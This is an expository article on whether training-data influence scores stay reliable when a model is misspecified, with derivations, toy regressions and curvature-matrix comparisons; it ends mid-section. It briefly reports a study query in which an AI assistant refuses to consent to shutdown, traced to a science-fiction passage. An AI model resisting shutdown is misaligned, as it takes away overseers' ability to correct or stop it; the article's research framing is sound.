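# Reliability of training-data influence scores when the model is misspecified

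## Influence scores, misspecified models and three meanings of "reliable"

Training data attribution tries to trace a trained model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. It usually produces influence scores, each of which estimates how much one training example raises or lowers a chosen measure of the model's behaviour, such as its error on a test sentence or the probability it gives to a particular reply. The test input or behaviour being traced is called the query. Engineers use the scores to look for mislabelled or poisoned data and to curate training sets. Safety researchers use them to judge whether a model's reply repeats training text or reflects something more general.

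One query in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to a shutdown. For a model with 810 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the 20 highest-scoring training sequences shared short strings of words with the dialogue but had little else to do with it. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the highest-scoring sequence was a science fiction passage in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its human crew to stay. This difference suggests something about how larger models generalise only if the scores are sound.

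One reason to doubt influence scores is that the method comes from statistics, where textbook theory commonly assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Hardly anyone would assume this of a language model. A model family is misspecified when no setting reproduces that process, and how much this matters depends on what one wants from a score.

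### Origins

The influence function began in robust statistics, the study of estimators that hold up when the data stray somewhat from the assumed model, so mild misspecification was part of the subject from early on. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated the influence function as essentially the first derivative of an estimator, with the estimator viewed as a function of a probability distribution. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, had the more practical aim of judging how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit. Cook and Weisberg (1982), in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, covered such diagnostics at book length.

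The two lines of work differ in their use of the true distribution. Cook (1986) pointed out that Hampel's curve depends on it, and thought the curve might be more of a hindrance than a help to someone who only wants to know what happens when the weight on one case changes. Scores for neural networks follow Cook, because they perturb the weights of examples in the actual training set.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique into deep learning with an implementation that works without writing out the full matrix of second derivatives. Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied it to were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues then applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters by approximating the curvature of the loss layer by layer. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training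 data* (2023) lists the model sizes in that work as 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

### Deriving the influence function

The training examples are z₁, …, zₙ and the parameters are θ. The per-example loss L(z, θ) grows as the model does worse on example z; for a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists the slope of this loss with respect to each parameter. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over all n examples. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of that average at θ̂, and describes how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum in each direction. The function f(θ) is the measure of behaviour specified by the query.

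Leave-one-out retraining is the most direct way to measure the effect of a training example z. The model is trained again on the other n − 1 examples, and the resulting change in f is the leave-one-out effect. Measuring this for every example in a training set of a million would take a million training runs. The influence function replaces the deletion with a very small change in z's weight, and calculus gives the effect of that change on f without retraining.

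Start by giving z a little extra weight ε, so that the fitted parameters become a function of ε:

θ̂(ε) minimises (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At a minimum the gradient is zero, whatever ε is:

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Now differentiate this condition with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term contributes H multiplied by the rate at which the parameters move. The second contributes the gradient of z alone, because everything else in it carries a factor of ε. So

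H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and hence dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The chain rule carries the movement of the parameters over to the query:

df/dε = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

This last expression is the influence function for the query, and an influence score is its computed value or an approximation to it. Each example starts with weight 1/n, so deleting one corresponds to ε = −1/n, and the predicted leave-one-out effect is −1/n times the score. When f is the loss on a test input, a training example with a positive score increases the test loss and one with a negative score reduces it (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). Some papers use the opposite sign.

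Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, as measuring the resistance of the other training points. If an example pulls the parameters in a direction that the rest of the data barely constrain, the parameters move a long way. They tested the effect of leaving H⁻¹ out on a simple classifier separating handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7, although many of them actually did harm.

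Suppose ten people wait for a bus, nine for 3 minutes and one for 23, and we fit a normal distribution to their waits with mean θ and variance fixed at 1. The loss for a wait of z minutes is ½(z − θ)² plus a constant, so θ̂ is the average wait, 5 minutes, and H is 1. The influence of the long wait on θ̂ is 23 − 5 = 18. Dividing by ten predicts that deleting it will lower the average by 1.8 minutes, but the average actually falls from 5 to 3, a drop of 2 minutes. The prediction is 10% too small, even though the derivative is exact, because deleting a point is a finite change and the derivative describes an infinitesimal one.

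Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), and that training has found that point. They include any regularisation, a penalty that discourages large parameter values, in L. None of these conditions concerns where the data came from. The bell curve is plainly the wrong model for bus waits, which cannot be negative and here include one enormous outlier, but every step of the calculus is still valid.

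### What counts as misspecification

A model family is misspecified when no parameter setting gives the true data-generating distribution. Because this is a property of the whole family, neither better optimisation nor more data can fix it. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) showed that the fitted parameters still converge, as data accumulate, to the best-fitting parameter, which minimises expected loss under the true distribution. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later monograph in *The Bactra Review*, remarks that it would be stupid to assume correct specification is at all common.

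For regression, where a model predicts an output from an input, *Models as Approximations II* (2016) gives a definition that is easier to picture. A fitted quantity is well specified if its value does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. For example, the slope of a straight line fitted to points on a curve is not well specified, because it changes with the part of the curve the inputs cover. If the points lay on a straight line, the slope would be the same whatever range the inputs covered.

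Four features of language modelling tend to come up under this heading, and they are not all the same kind of trouble.

Limited capacity is misspecification in the strict sense. A finite set of parameters cannot encode every regularity in human text, so the true distribution lies outside the model family. A fixed architecture also causes misspecification, which adding parameters does not remove. For example, a model that reads a limited stretch of preceding text cannot represent a dependence on anything earlier, and one whose output layer gives every possible next word some positive probability cannot reproduce a source in which some continuations never occur.

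Regularisation usually moves the minimum within the model family without changing the family itself. Even if the family contained the true distribution, penalised training would still miss it, because the penalty biases the fit. Only a constraint that forbids some parameter settings outright makes the family smaller.

Training documents are also not independent draws. Websites copy one another, and one author may write thousands of pages. This dependence does not determine whether some parameter setting gives the right distribution for a single document. It mainly affects how much information n documents carry, since a thousand near-copies carry far less than a thousand unrelated pages. A statistician who treats independence as part of the model would call its failure misspecification too. But either problem can occur without the other, and *Misspecified models with dependent observations*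 (White and Domowitz, 1982) addresses the case where they occur together.

Grosse and colleagues name two further departures in large networks that are unrelated to whether the model is true: the minimum is often not unique, and training usually stops before reaching one. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "specification" in an unrelated sense, to mean the choice of which counterfactual question a score addresses.

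### Three meanings of "reliable"

Calling an influence score "reliable" may mean that it is correct as a derivative, predicts the result of retraining, or is stable across samples. A score can meet any one of these criteria and fail another, and misspecification affects some of them more than others.

A score is correct as a derivative when it equals the rate at which f changes with the weight on z, with the parameters following the minimum as the weight changes. For a small convex model, one can check this by changing the weight slightly, refitting the model and comparing the score with the resulting rate of change in f. The check is harder to define for a neural network. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) observe in *Under the Influence* that the formula assumes a true minimum and a positive-definite Hessian (one whose curvature is upward in every direction), and that neural networks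 usually have neither. Practical methods also replace H with an approximation that takes less compute to invert, which adds further error.

Predicting the effect of retraining is a stronger requirement, because it concerns finite changes and a whole training run. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) distinguish sensitivity from contribution. Contribution is what an example did to the model during training, and retraining is the accepted way to measure it. Sensitivity is how strongly the finished model responds to the example now, which they measure by training the finished model further, with and without the example, and taking the difference. They argue that derivative-based scores estimate sensitivity, but that people have been judging them by the standard for contribution.

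A score that is an accurate derivative can also accurately predict the effect of removing an example. Koh and Liang took a logistic regression classifier (a simple convex model) for ten handwritten digits and picked the 500 training images with the largest scores for one misclassified test image. They deleted each image in turn and retrained, and the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual ones. But even in a convex model, a score can be an accurate derivative and still predict the effect of removal poorly. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) report in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removals in logistic regression once the number of parameters is comparable to the number of examples.

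#### The linear datamodeling score

Deleting examples one at a time and retraining takes too much computation for routine testing, and for a large model the effect of one example is tiny compared with the variation between training runs. The usual test of whether scores predict retraining is therefore the linear datamodeling score, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TRAK*. They argued that a method that can quantify each example's importance should predict what happens when the training set changes. They considered it subjective to judge the top-ranked examples by eye, and visual similarity between two images does not show whether one influenced how the model treats the other. They also noted that success at a side task, such as finding mislabelled data, may depend too much on the details of that task.

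The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each containing the same fraction of the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the query measure f.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples in it. The sum is the attribution method's prediction.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and outcomes, which compares only their rank order, and average it over queries.

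A value of 1 means the scores put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means no relation. Park and colleagues advise training 100 to 500 models. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses 100 subsets, trains several times on each with different random seeds, and averages over up to 2,000 queries.

The test adds up scores, which assumes that examples act independently, so if two documents matter only in combination, no set of individual scores can represent their effect. The test also uses rank correlation, and *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions leaves rank correlation unchanged. Scores that are all ten times too small would therefore get the same result, which is a problem because underestimation is the error Rubinstein and Hopkins found.

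Noise also lowers the result. Training twice on identical data with different seeds can give different models, so Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the effect of a change in the data is properly a distribution over training runs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) calculate how this affects the test in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. Let λ be the variance of f between seeds on the same subset, divided by the variance of its expected value between subsets. With R seeds per subset, and ordinary (Pearson) correlation instead of rank correlation, the measured value is the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R). Their median estimate of λ was 3.43 for a small image classifier, so even with the customary five seeds the measured correlation would be about 23% below the true one. For GPT-2, an early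 language model, λ was 0.39, which lowers the correlation by about 4% with five seeds. Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating the seed variance directly, which takes as few as two runs per subset.

Retraining uses only the available data, not the true distribution, so a low linear datamodeling score is not evidence of misspecification. Interactions between examples, unfinished training and seed noise can all produce a low score even when the model family contains the true distribution.

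#### Stability across samples

If a laboratory had collected its web text a month earlier from the same sources, the fitted parameters would differ, and so would H and both gradients. The same document would then get a different score for the same query. A score is stable across samples if this difference is small. This stability matters for conclusions about a kind of document or a way of training, not just about one finished model. Stability across seeds is a separate property, which *f-INE* (2025) measures by comparing an example's scores in three training runs on the same data.

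Statisticians measure this stability with a standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and its average over repeated samples. Here it does matter whether the model is correct. White found that the standard tests are invalid under misspecification, but more general versions remain valid. Part of the problem comes from fitting a straight line to a curve, because a new sample has different inputs, which change the slope even if the outputs have no noise.

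In the bus queue example, the influence of a 23-minute wait on the fitted centre is 23 minus the sample average, or 18, so it varies from sample to sample exactly as much as the average does. Trusting the bell curve's variance of one gives a standard error of 1/√10, or about 0.3 minutes. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) calls such estimates "model-trusting". The ten waits have a variance of 40, which gives a standard error of 2 minutes. The influence of 18 is the correct derivative under either calculation, but the model-trusting figure understates its uncertainty by a factor of six.

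## What a score measures when no parameter is true

When no parameter setting is true, the fitted parameters θ̂ estimate the best-fitting setting, and an influence score is a derivative of that best fit. Statisticians were already studying the best-fitting setting in the 1960s.

### The best-fitting parameter

Let P be the distribution from which the training examples come. In symbols, the best-fitting parameter θ* satisfies:

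θ* minimises E_P[L(z, θ)].

This definition needs a loss, a model family and a source of data, but no true parameter. When the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, as it is for language models, θ* also has a second description. Write p(z) for the true probability of example z and q_θ(z) for the probability that the model gives it. Then

E_P[−log q_θ(z)] = E_P[−log p(z)] + E_P[log p(z) − log q_θ(z)].

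The first term on the right is the entropy of the source, which does not depend on θ. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the truth, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Minimising expected loss therefore picks the member of the family closest to the truth in this sense. If the family contains the truth, θ* is the true parameter. Otherwise a gap remains between the closest member and the truth. More data bring θ̂ closer to θ*, but *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) stresses that they will not close this gap.

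The closest member can still be far from the true distribution. With its variance held at 1, the best-fitting bell curve for the bus queue matches the true average wait exactly, but it assigns almost no probability to the 23-minute wait that one passenger had.

White credited Robert Berk and Peter Huber with first considering, independently of each other, the question behind his convergence result. Berk worked in a Bayesian framework and mentioned the information-theoretic interpretation in passing. Huber, in 1967, gave very general conditions under which the estimate converges to a well-defined limit even if the model is incorrect. White made the information-theoretic interpretation central, and cautioned that although the limit exists, it may or may not be the quantity an investigator cares about.

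The influence function carries over to θ* directly. *Models as Approximations II* defines it by mixing into P a small share t of extra copies of z and asking how fast the best fit moves:

IF(z) = d/dt θ*((1 − t)P + tδ_z) at t = 0,

where δ_z is the distribution that always produces z. The same differentiation as before gives −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*), where H is now the Hessian of the expected loss. Replace P by the training set and this becomes the formula already derived for θ̂. An influence score thus has a population counterpart, the pull of an example on the best available approximation, and that counterpart exists whether or not the approximation is perfect.

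### The argument, premise by premise

The derivation of the influence function rests on three premises, all of them about the training problem.

1. The fitted parameters minimise the weighted training loss, and continue to do so as the weight on z changes slightly.
2. The loss has continuous second derivatives with respect to the parameters.
3. The Hessian H is invertible. The implicit function theorem, a standard result of calculus, then guarantees exactly one smooth path θ̂(ε) through the fitted parameters.

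Together, these conditions ensure that the derivative exists and equals the formula, and none of them involves P. The training set is treated as a fixed list, whose values could be arbitrary. The argument also doesn't need the strict convexity that Koh and Liang assumed, since a local minimum with an invertible Hessian is enough for a derivative that follows that minimum.

A true model does not guarantee that these premises hold. Suppose that ice cream sales are a linear function of temperature, plus noise, and that the data record the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The family contains the truth, but infinitely many pairs of coefficients describe it equally well, so H has no inverse and the influence on either coefficient is undefined. By contrast, the bus queue model was false but had a valid derivative.

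Neural networks break the premises. Their training stops short of a minimum, and their Hessian is often singular, as Zhu and Cangelosi note. Many also contain units with a kink in their response, where second derivatives do not exist. These problems would arise even if the model family contained the true distribution. The usual fix is to replace H with the Fisher matrix G and add damping to make the matrix invertible. The accuracy of that replacement, however, depends on how well the model fits.

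### One example, two training sets, opposite scores

So the derivative still exists under misspecification, but its value comes to depend on the other examples in the training set. *Models as Approximations I* proves that, for least squares, the best-fitting line changes with the distribution of the inputs if and only if the average response is nonlinear in the inputs.

A straight line cannot pass through three different points on the curve y = x², even when the data have no noise. With inputs −1, 0 and 1, the outputs are 1, 0 and 1, and the best line has slope 0 and intercept 2/3. With inputs 0, 1 and 2, the outputs are 0, 1 and 4, and the best line has slope 2 and intercept −1/3. In both cases the residuals, the outputs minus the line's predictions, are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3 from left to right. Because none of the residuals is zero, removing any one point would change the fitted line, even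 though every label is correct.

The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to both training sets, so we can compare their scores between the sets for the same query. The query is the line's prediction at x = 1, where the correct answer is 1, and the loss is half the squared residual. The score of a training point is then its residual times a curvature factor, (1, 1)H⁻¹(1, x)ᵀ, where x is the point's input and H is the average of (1, x)ᵀ(1, x) over the training set.

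| Training inputs | Fitted line | Prediction at x = 1 | Score of (0, 0) | Score of (1, 1) | Score of the third point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −2/3 | 5/6 | −1/6 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2x − 1/3 | 5/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

The scores of both shared points change sign between the two training sets. The point (1, 1) raises the prediction at 1 in the first set, where the line passes below it, but lowers the prediction in the second, where the line passes above it. Retraining without (1, 1) confirms the reversal, since the prediction falls from 2/3 to −1 in the first set and rises from 5/3 to 2 in the second. These changes match the scores in direction but not in size, as expected with three data points.

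Scores can vary with the training set even when the model is true, because the curvature factor depends on the other inputs through H. For (1, 1), the factor is 5/2 in the first set and 1 in the second. For (0, 0), it is 1 in both, so the whole change from −2/3 to 1/3 comes from the residual. If the true function were a straight line, a point's residual would converge, with enough data, to the noise in its own label, whichever other inputs were sampled. Here the fitted line moves with the inputs sampled, and a point that was above it ends up below.

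This happens with real data too. *Models as Approximations I* fits a linear regression to the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, using six characteristics of the tracts as inputs. The coefficient on the percentage of minority residents is about 0.12 with a standard error of about 0.16, which looks like no relation. *Models as Approximations II* refits the regression repeatedly, each time giving most weight to tracts near a chosen percentage. The coefficient appears to be negative where the percentage is low and positive where it is high. If the coefficient were well specified, reweighting by the inputs would leave it unchanged. Researchers with data mostly from opposite ends of the range would draw opposite conclusions, even if their arithmetic were correct.

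Scores computed on one data mixture therefore need not carry over to another. Suppose a laboratory scores its web documents with a model trained mostly on prose, then doubles the share of computer code and trains again. If the model lacks the capacity to fit both perfectly, the extra code changes how it balances the two, and a document that once raised a prediction may now lower it. A laboratory that reuses the old scores to filter the new mixture is assuming that the documents' effects have not changed in this way.

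Regularisation can produce the same dependence on the input distribution even when the model family contains the truth. *Models as Approximations II* shows this for ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Even when the response is truly linear, the penalised coefficients depend on the input distribution unless the penalty matrix is proportional to the inputs' second-moment matrix, in which case all coefficients shrink by the same factor. A penalty fixed in advance would meet that condition only by coincidence. Sensitivity to the mixture is therefore a poor test of misspecification for a network trained with weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights.

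### High scores and bad labels

People search for mislabelled examples by looking for large influence, reasoning that a highly influential example must be odd. A result in *Models as Approximations II* shows when that reasoning is good. A fitted quantity is well specified if and only if, at every input, the average influence over all the labels the input might receive is zero. The influences of labels above and below the fit then cancel, and a single example's influence comes from the noise in its label, possibly magnified by an unusual input. When the quantity is misspecified, examples at some inputs shift it in a consistent direction on average, however carefully anyone labels them.

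Ranking training points by their influence on their own loss is a common way to look for bad labels, but it can flag a correct label and miss a wrong one, as the three points on the parabola show. In the first training set, the point (0, 0) ranks first, with a score of 4/9 in absolute value against 5/18 for each of the others, although its label is correct. Changing that label from 0 to 1 makes it wrong, but all three outputs then equal 1, so a flat line fits them exactly and every residual and influence score is zero.

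This is a contrived case, and a search for bad labels can still work where labelling errors are much larger than the model's errors of approximation. But the scores alone cannot tell anyone which situation they are in. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, give a decomposition for linear regression that shows why. They write the prediction at a test input x₀ as the prediction of the best-fitting line plus three deviations. Let X be the matrix of training inputs, ε the vector of label noise, δ the vector of gaps between the truth and the best-fitting line at those inputs, λ the strength of the ridge penalty, w* the best-fitting coefficients, and S the matrix XᵀX + λI. Then

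prediction = x₀ᵀw* + x₀ᵀS⁻¹Xᵀε + x₀ᵀS⁻¹Xᵀδ − λx₀ᵀS⁻¹w*.

The prediction at x₀ gives the noise ε and the misspecification error δ the same weights, x₀ᵀS⁻¹Xᵀ, so only their sum for each training example affects the fit. An influence score uses the residual, which also combines the two, so a mislabelled example and a correct example that the model cannot fit may get the same score. Telling them apart requires information from outside the score, such as a second label for the same input or a more flexible model. In the parabola example, adding x² as an input to the original data reduces every residual and influence score to zero, but one could not infer this remedy from the ranking of the three points.

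### Is the derivative worth having?

Even an exactly calculated influence score may be of no use if the model is wrong. If a straight line is fitted to a parabola, for example, the rate at which its slope responds to a data point may interest nobody. David Freedman made a well-known objection of this kind to sandwich variance estimates, and others have made it about best-fitting parameters generally. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) accepts that a fitting procedure targets the best-fitting parameter, but points out that this does not make a selected gene causal or a calibration transferable to a new hospital. *On the role of parametrization in models with a misspecified nuisance component* (2024) considers a parameter that means the same thing in the real distribution and in the fitted model. It studies whether standard methods can recover the parameter's true value, not just a best fit,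 when some other part of the model is wrong.

Davison, Koch and Koh (2019), in *Comment*, raised this objection to the two *Models as Approximations* papers, identifying the target of inference as a main point of disagreement. The second paper treats defining a quantity and judging whether it is meaningful as separate problems. Once a slope is defined under every distribution, analysts can decide where it is informative. That is reasonable, but it does not yet answer the sceptic's question.

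When no parameter is true, it is easier to say what an attribution score measures than what a regression coefficient measures. A doctor who fits a line to patients' blood pressure wants to learn about the patients, whereas someone tracing a chatbot's reply wants to learn about the chatbot. The 2022 review *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* remarks that machine learning often makes the best-fitting parameter the parameter of interest by construction. Attribution goes a step further, because its object is usually θ̂ itself, the particular weights of the deployed model. A language model that fails to match human text still has a definite response to its training data.

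The reply works well for debugging. The line fitted to inputs 0, 1 and 2 predicts 17/3, or about 5.7, at x = 3, where the true value is 9. The scores for this prediction are −2/3 for (0, 0), −2/3 for (1, 1) and 4/3 for (2, 4), so giving more weight to the last point, or less to either of the others, would raise the prediction. This is true of the fitted line even though a line is the wrong model, and it is what an engineer who has to keep the line would want to know. But the engineer should not conclude that (0, 0) and (1, 1) are at fault because they pull the prediction the wrong way. Both points are accurate, and the error comes from using a line.

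When the model is misspecified, an influence score is not enough to support conclusions about the source of the data. Suppose an investigator finds that posts from one medical forum raise a model's loss on health questions, and concludes that the forum gives bad advice. The score supports the finding about loss but not the conclusion about the advice. Accurate posts could have the same effect if the forum's patients differ from those in the test questions and the model cannot represent the difference. To judge the advice, the investigator would have to check it against medical knowledge. Nor does the score measure a document's general worth, since it could change with the training mixture even if the document stayed the same. The accurate point (1, 1), for example, pushed the prediction at 1 in opposite directions in the two training sets, though in neither did it push the prediction further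 from the truth.

Many of the claims safety researchers want to make fall between these cases. Grosse and colleagues found a link between the spaceship story and the shutdown dialogue in one model, and a claim about that model requires only a sufficiently accurate derivative, not a true distribution. The claim that science fiction teaches language models to resist shutdown is broader. It covers a whole genre and models not yet trained, so one model's scores cannot establish it. It could be tested in the same way as the reweighting exercise on the Los Angeles data, by changing the training mixture, refitting, and checking whether the genre's influence keeps the same sign. Refitting takes seconds with 505 census tracts, but with a large language model it requires further training runs, which influence scores were meant to avoid.

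## Three curvature matrices that agree only when the model is true

For large networks, the usual fix is to replace the Hessian H with the Fisher matrix G. This avoids inverting negative curvature, which would predict that the parameters move the wrong way. Some researchers use the gradient second-moment matrix C instead. The classical reason for treating the three matrices as interchangeable is a theorem that assumes the model is true. If the model is misspecified, replacing H with G or C can therefore distort a score even where the derivative itself is valid.

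### The information matrix equality

Split each example z into an input x and a label y. For a language model, x is the preceding text and y is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model gives label y the probability q(y|x), the real labels follow p(y|x), and the loss L is −log q(y|x). All three matrices are averages over the same inputs:

- H is the average of ∇²L with the real labels.
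- C is the average of ∇L∇Lᵀ with the real labels.
- G is the average of ∇L∇Lᵀ with labels drawn from the model.

H measures curvature, while C measures how much the gradient varies from one example to the next, so it is not obvious that they should ever agree. To see when they do, differentiate −log q twice:

∇²L = ∇L∇Lᵀ − ∇²q/q.

This identity holds for every example, whatever produced its label. Averaging it over labels drawn from the model means multiplying each term by q(y|x) and summing over y. The last term becomes Σ ∇²q(y|x), the second derivative of the sum of the probabilities. That sum is 1 whatever the parameters are, so its second derivative is zero. With labels from the model, the average of ∇²L therefore equals the average of ∇L∇Lᵀ, which is G. If p(y|x) = q(y|x) at every input, the real labels have the same distribution as the model's, and H = G = C.

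Statisticians call this agreement the information matrix equality. It concerns only the distribution of labels given the inputs, so the model need not describe how the inputs arise. The standard proof requires smooth outputs. Soen and Sun (2021), in *On the Variance of the Fisher Information for Deep Learning*, prove the equality for networks with smooth activation functions and note that it fails for ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

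The equality also holds only in expectation. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that for C to approach G on a real training set, the model family must contain the true distribution and there must be enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to find it. They think both conditions are unlikely to hold in machine learning.

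They also object to C's usual name, the "empirical Fisher", because it suggests that C estimates G from data. Estimating G requires labels sampled from the model, but C uses the training labels. Sampling one label per input gives an unbiased estimate of G and takes the same amount of computation as C.

### The term that separates H from G

A network computes outputs u(x, θ) and then turns them into probabilities. In a language model there is one output for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function exponentiates the outputs and rescales them to sum to 1. Applying the chain rule twice to the loss gives

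∇²L = JᵀSJ + Σₖ eₖ∇²uₖ.

Here J holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and S holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The error on output k, eₖ, is the probability the model gave to token k, minus 1 if k was the actual next token. For half squared error, eₖ is the prediction minus the label.

With softmax outputs, S does not depend on the label at all. It equals the covariance matrix that the errors would have if the labels came from the model, so the average of JᵀSJ is exactly G. Hence

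H = G + R, where R is the average of Σₖ eₖ∇²uₖ.

*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) describes G as capturing the curvature of the loss function but omitting the curvature of the model. R is the omitted term, in which the network's second derivatives are weighted by the output errors.

R is zero if the errors average to zero at each input, even if individual errors are large. With real labels, the average of eₖ at input x is q(k|x) − p(k|x), which is zero when the model's probabilities are right.

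R is also zero when the outputs are linear in the parameters, because then ∇²uₖ is zero. Logistic regression is such a model, so H = G there even when the model is false. Koh and Liang's test on handwritten digits used logistic regression, so it could not have shown how dropping R affects a score. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) describe an intermediate case in *Better Hessians Matter*. In a ReLU network, changing the weights of a single layer moves the outputs linearly, except at the kinks, so R's entries within a layer are zero and H and G differ only in the entries that link two layers. This does not hold for language models, because their attention layers contain softmax functions.

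For C to equal G, the spread of the errors must also match the model's. In the bus queue example, the model is a bell curve with variance fixed at 1, so H and G are both 1, but C is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 36. (The variance of 40 given earlier comes from dividing by nine instead of ten.) The influence of the 23-minute wait on the average is 18 with H or G, and 0.5 with C. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) give the general version of this example in *On the interplay between noise and curvature* and point out that more data would not bring C any closer to H.

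### Two small fits

The bus queue example has one parameter and no R. To show the effect of R, we fit the curve exp(θx) to the points (1, 3) and (2, 0) by minimizing half the squared error. The best fit is θ = 0, a flat line at height 1, where the gradients in the table sum to zero. We sum the matrices over the two points instead of averaging them, which doesn't affect the comparisons.

| Point | Prediction | Error | Gradient | Part of G | Part of R | Part of C |
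|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | −2 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 0 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

So G = 5, C = 8 and H = 5 + 2 = 7. As the first point gains weight, θ rises at a rate of 2/H = 2/7, or about 0.286. Using G instead of H gives 2/5, which is 40% too high, and using C gives 2/8, which is 12.5% too low. Refitting with 1% more weight on the first point gives θ = 0.00284, close to the 0.00286 predicted using H. The predictions using G and C are 0.0040 and 0.0025.

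Suppose the two points stand for a large population in which every input of 1 has the label 3 and every input of 2 has the label 0. The labels then have no noise, so noise can't explain the gap, and the ratio stays at 7 to 5 to 8 however much data one collects. The errors at each input never cancel, because no curve of this form passes through both points.

C came closer to H than G did only because of the scale chosen for the loss. Multiplying the loss by 10 changes neither the best fit nor the effect of a 1% reweighting. H, G and the gradients all rise tenfold, so the predictions from H and G do not change. C rises a hundredfold, so its prediction falls to a tenth of its previous value.

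With a single parameter, the wrong matrix multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking of examples stays the same, but with more parameters the ranking may change. An example is a linear regression on two equally common groups, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The labels have variance 1 in the first group and 9 in the second. The model has one coefficient per group and gets both means right, but it assumes a variance of 1 in both groups. The query is the prediction at (1, 1), which is the sum of the two coefficients.

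Both H and G are diagonal with entries 1/2 and 1/2, while C has entries 1/2 and 9/2. Compare an example in the first group whose label lies 2 above the fit with an example in the second group whose label lies 3 above it:

| Matrix | Score of the first-group example | Score of the second-group example |
|---|---|---|
| H or G | 2 ÷ 1/2 = 4 | 3 ÷ 1/2 = 6 |
| C | 2 ÷ 1/2 = 4 | 3 ÷ 9/2 ≈ 0.67 |

H gives the correct order. Each coefficient is the mean of its group, so in groups of equal size a label 3 above the mean shifts the query 1.5 times as much as a label 2 above it. C reverses the ranking because it divides by the noise in each group. This division would be harmless if the noise were equal in every group, since C would then be a multiple of H, as Thomas and colleagues note for least squares. When the noise differs, anyone using C to find the data behind a behaviour will tend to overlook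 examples from noisy sources.

The model in this example is wrong only about the variance, and G is unaffected. In the exponential fit, the model was wrong about the mean, and G failed too. So in regression, G tolerates a misspecified variance but C does not. A softmax model has no separate variance to get wrong, because its probabilities determine both the average error and the spread. If the probabilities are right at every input, all three matrices agree.

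### Measurements on neural networks

The people who first compared these matrices in practice were mostly interested in faster training, not attribution. Kunstner and colleagues wanted to know whether the popular use of C to approximate curvature was justified. In one test, they separated two classes of points with logistic regression, which implicitly assumes that the classes have the same covariance. C approximated G well at the minimum when the covariances were equal, but when they differed it could be arbitrarily wrong, even at the minimum and with plenty of data. The misspecified classifiers reached accuracies of at least 85%, compared with 73% for the well-specified one, so good performance is no evidence that C is safe to use.

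Thomas and colleagues computed all three matrices exactly for small image classifiers. To do this, they shrank the images from three standard datasets to 7 by 7 greyscale pixels. They trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to small convolutional networks, for 750,000 steps each. Early in training, H pointed in different directions from G and C, but the three soon lined up closely. H and G were also nearly equal in size, while C was larger. These results are encouraging for the use of G, although networks with 49-pixel inputs are very different from language models.

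Li, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets*, reached the opposite conclusion about the size of C. On synthetic data that a network could separate easily, C shrank towards zero as training converged, but H did not. On harder data, including two standard image datasets, the largest eigenvalues of C (its size along its main directions) ended at least ten times smaller than those of H. The leading directions of the two matrices still lined up, as in the other study.

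Both findings make sense if we consider how often a model's confident predictions are correct. Suppose a two-label classifier with a single output gives one label a probability of 0.99 on many inputs. The table shows the factors that multiply the network's derivatives in C, G and R.

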